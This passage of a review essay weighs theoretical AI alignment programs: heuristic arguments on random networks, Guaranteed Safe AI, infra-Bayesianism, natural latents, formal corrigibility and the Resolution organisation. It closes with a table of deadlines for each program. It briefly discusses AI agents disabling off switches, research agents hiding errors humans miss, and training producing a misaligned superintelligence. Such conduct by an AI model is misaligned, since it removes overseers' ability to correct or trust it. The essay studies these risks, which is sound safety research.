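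The method's advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer hold once the weights aren't random. They conjecture that some analysis of the weights can match any sampling method, given a record of how training produced those weights. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that people could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

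ARC is now putting more effort into this agenda. Its executive director wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the agenda would be the main focus for six months, and ARC has opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. The contest gives outsiders an easy way to contribute, and similar ease of entry helped the overoptimization curves. But the contest can't show whether the approach works on trained networks.

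### Safety through formal verification

David "davidad" Dalrymple and colleagues set out Guaranteed Safe AI in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system's behaviour satisfies the specification in that model. The UK research agency ARIA funds a programme along these lines, *Safeguarded AI*, with £59 million.

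The original plan, from early 2024, was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that requires such guarantees. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme moved £18 million from training specialized models to building verification tools for general ones. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The programme ends in late 2027.

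Its best supporting evidence comes from HACMS, an earlier American project. Formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. This shows that verification works when people can write down what the software should do.

The effects of an AI agent are much harder to specify. One of Ammann's examples limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Impact measures needed the same baseline, and nobody found a good definition of it outside simple games. Supermartingale certificates, another of the programme's tools, look more promising. They show that a measure of danger doesn't rise on average. Steinhardt recommended this approach instead of logic in 2013. An AI system can find the certificate, which is the hard part, and a small, trusted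 program can check it.

Verification has therefore held up better than the gatekeeper plan. The programme may well produce safer software and power grids, but that would not show that people can verify the AI systems that wrote the software.

### Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents

An ordinary Bayesian learner has good guarantees if one of its hypotheses is true, but an agent smaller than its world can't count on having a true hypothesis. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case.

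Suppose a robot knows only that the probability of a door being locked is between 20% and 60%. Trying the door earns 10 if it is open and nothing if it is locked, while a detour earns 5 for certain. In the worst case, trying the door earns an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot takes the detour. Kosoy and Appel have proved limits on how much such a learner loses over many rounds, compared with the best result it could have guaranteed. Unlike the theorems on logical induction, these limits include a rate, so they apply after a finite time.

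John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents concerns whether two minds that describe the world differently must share some concepts. A natural latent of two observations explains everything they have in common, and anyone can work it out from either observation alone. For two long series of flips of the same biased coin, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent.

Now suppose a second mind uses another variable, M, that also explains everything the observations have in common. Given M, the two observations are independent. But each determines Λ, and two independent variables can both determine the same quantity only if it is constant. So anyone who knows M also knows Λ. Wentworth and Lorell proved that this result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

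The result suggests that separately trained networks should share such concepts, which experimenters could look for. No prominent experiment has tested either theory this way on a large language model, so both are roughly where logical induction was in 2016, with sound theorems and little use by outsiders.

### Corrigibility and the cost of agreement

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In two papers for the AAAI conference in January 2026, Aran Nayebi asked how much communication alignment requires, and whether corrigibility requires less of it. The model has N agents, people included, who exchange messages until they approximately agree on M objectives. Even if they all reason perfectly with unlimited computing power, in the worst case they need at least on the order of

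$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon) \ \text{bits}$$

where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. Under more realistic assumptions about communication, the requirement grows to about MN²D, where D is the number of states of the world that matter. A hundred separate yes-or-no facts can produce about 10³⁰ states.

One objection is that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from trillions of words of text. Nayebi correctly replied that the bound counts this information wherever it comes from, but developers do pretraining anyway, so alignment could still require little extra work. The bounds also describe the worst case, whereas real values have structure that a learner can exploit.

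Nayebi's remedy is to align systems with a few objectives that most people can accept. The proposed agent defers to people, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task, in that order of priority. No gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective. Nayebi proved that optimal behaviour for such an agent is corrigible over many steps, and that small errors in learning or planning increase the chance of failure only in proportion to their size. The result holds no matter how irrational the person is, so it avoids a weakness of the 2016 off-switch game, in which the robot might ignore people it considered unreliable.

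A strict ranking can paralyse an agent, because the agent must choose an action expected to be even a billionth better for deference, however badly that action does the task. Nayebi answers that the four safety objectives test only the next step, such as whether the agent waited for approval, so they don't depend on uncertain forecasts. The test for irreversible effects, however, still compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing. Nayebi leaves open how much it would cost developers to train a language model this way.

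### Resolution and "higher confidence"

Resolution is the largest institutional effort in this kind of research. People from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus launched it as Sequent in June 2026. They renamed it two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already using that name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

Of the $160 million from Coefficient Giving, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution reported that six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. In 2016 the same funder consulted 12 reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000.

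Resolution argued in its launch post that AI companies mostly react to problems, which produces methods that work but no understanding of when they will fail. It uses "higher confidence" to mean having principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect that good behaviour in tests will continue in situations people can't control. These reasons might come from a better understanding of deep learning or from asymptotic guarantees, such as a proof that debate training leads to a tolerably low rate of unsafe behaviour given enough time and data.

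Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. It doesn't expect to prove the guarantees for neural networks themselves. Earlier formalisms mostly lost their guarantees in the step from assumptions to real training. Resolution also acknowledged that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale.

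Resolution argues that several partial successes might fill each other's gaps. Learning theory could show whether training reaches the honest strategies that debate theorems assume, and debate could supply the judgements that learning theory can't. Resolution therefore plans to run several research areas under separate directors, with 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028.

Its founders also influenced other research programs. The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million program that helped fund ARC's work on random networks. The institute also supported Nayebi's papers. If several of these research programs succeed or fail together, the shared judgement of a few people may be part of the reason.

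### When proofs are cheap

Automation is central to Resolution's plan. Irving argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof and AI systems are best at tasks with checkable answers. Proofs have also become cheaper. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) describes ten AI solutions to open mathematical problems that cost an average of about $200 each in computation.

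Automated proving would have helped some of the older formalisms. It might have caught the error in the prover-estimator theorem, or the missing condition in the theorem on unhackable rewards, before publication. It would also have saved Fallenstein and Kumar a lot of work in HOL. But proof-based tiling didn't fade for lack of proofs, and researchers couldn't have learned from any theorem what "doing nothing" means for a language model, or how many real arguments are stable enough for debate.

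Irving also considers definitions the creative part of the work. He hopes the right ones are simple enough for talented theorists to make progress in six months or a year, since few people have tried. However, comparing alignment to mathematics is optimistic. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems, pointed out that the AI system behind the ten solutions drew on more than a century of accumulated theory. Alignment researchers have only about a decade of formal work to draw on, and many of its definitions didn't fit the AI systems that developers went on to build.

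Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) gave a more general warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They contrasted crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, with fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some fuzzy tasks. If developers train AI research agents to win human approval on these tasks, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to notice.

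The mistakes may also be correlated, because copies of a model share their weights and training. Suppose ten papers support the claim that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

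Irving and Jacob Pfau co-wrote the warning in May and also helped found Resolution in June. Resolution cites the warning in its launch post and admits that automation may not work in time. Its answer is to use theory and experiments as two different filters for false progress. That should help as long as the filters fail for different reasons, which is doubtful if one AI model chooses the definition, proves the theorem and designs the experiment.

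The evidence from automated experiments has a similar limit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and cautions that its results may not extend to open-ended research. Ammann likewise expects that as AI systems produce more proofs in formal verification, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The scarce skill is then judging whether a definition describes a real system, which a proof checker can't do.

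### What each program would need to show

The KL penalty took about three years to reach language models, and debate took six. Irving's most likely date for superintelligence is two or three years away. If he is right, at the old pace most of these programs would reach language models too late, so mid-2028 is a reasonable outer deadline. The table lists results that would make each program resemble a theory that held up.

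| Program | What it would need to show | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | A correct prediction, made before training, of how a change in the data alters a large model's behaviour, and a developer who acts on it | End of 2027 |
| Heuristic arguments | Better estimates than sampling for a rare failure, in a small trained network and then in a language model | End of 2027, then mid-2028 |
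| Guaranteed Safe AI | Verified software that survives independent attack and stays in use, then a usable specification for an AI agent's effects | End of 2027, then mid-2028 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A practical algorithm that beats standard methods when its model of the world is wrong | Mid-2028 |
| Natural latents | The same latents in separately trained networks, by a test that researchers fix in advance | End of 2027 |
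| Formal corrigibility | A language-model agent that leaves its off switch alone when disabling it would pay, and still works well | End of 2027 |

Singular learning theory has the best chance of meeting its deadline, because researchers already take the relevant measurements on large models. ARC has the most impressive numerical results, but going from random to trained networks is a much bigger step than any it has taken so far. Infra-Bayesianism is the least likely to succeed in time, since it would need an efficient algorithm before anyone could run the experiment. If by mid-2028 Resolution can't name at least one training decision at an AI company that its work changed, its own description of earlier theory nonprofits will apply to it too.

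### Where the traits may mislead

These deadlines favour work on current systems. A program aimed at systems that don't exist yet can't have much contact with experiment, so its low score may reflect its target more than its quality. The traits also predict adoption rather than safety. Someone choosing between the KL penalty and quantilizers by closeness to training would have picked the KL penalty, although only a quantilizer caps the risk of a one-in-a-million disaster.

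Irving gives another reason not to rely on today's experiments. A Go program that trains against a fixed, weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Developers notice this failure because the program plays poorly, and they can fix it. If human supervision is the weak opponent and training produces a misaligned superintelligence, they may not get another attempt.

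Still, researchers can sometimes test a theory on a stand-in. Barnes and Christiano discovered obfuscated arguments by using human debaters, years before language models could debate well enough to exploit them. So it is fair to ask even a long-range program for one small experiment whose result its theory predicts. Researchers could run such an experiment now for natural latents and formal corrigibility. Nayebi's lower bounds need a different test because they concern what no method can achieve in the worst case. Researchers have to check the proof and then find out how closely real disagreements about values resemble that worst case.
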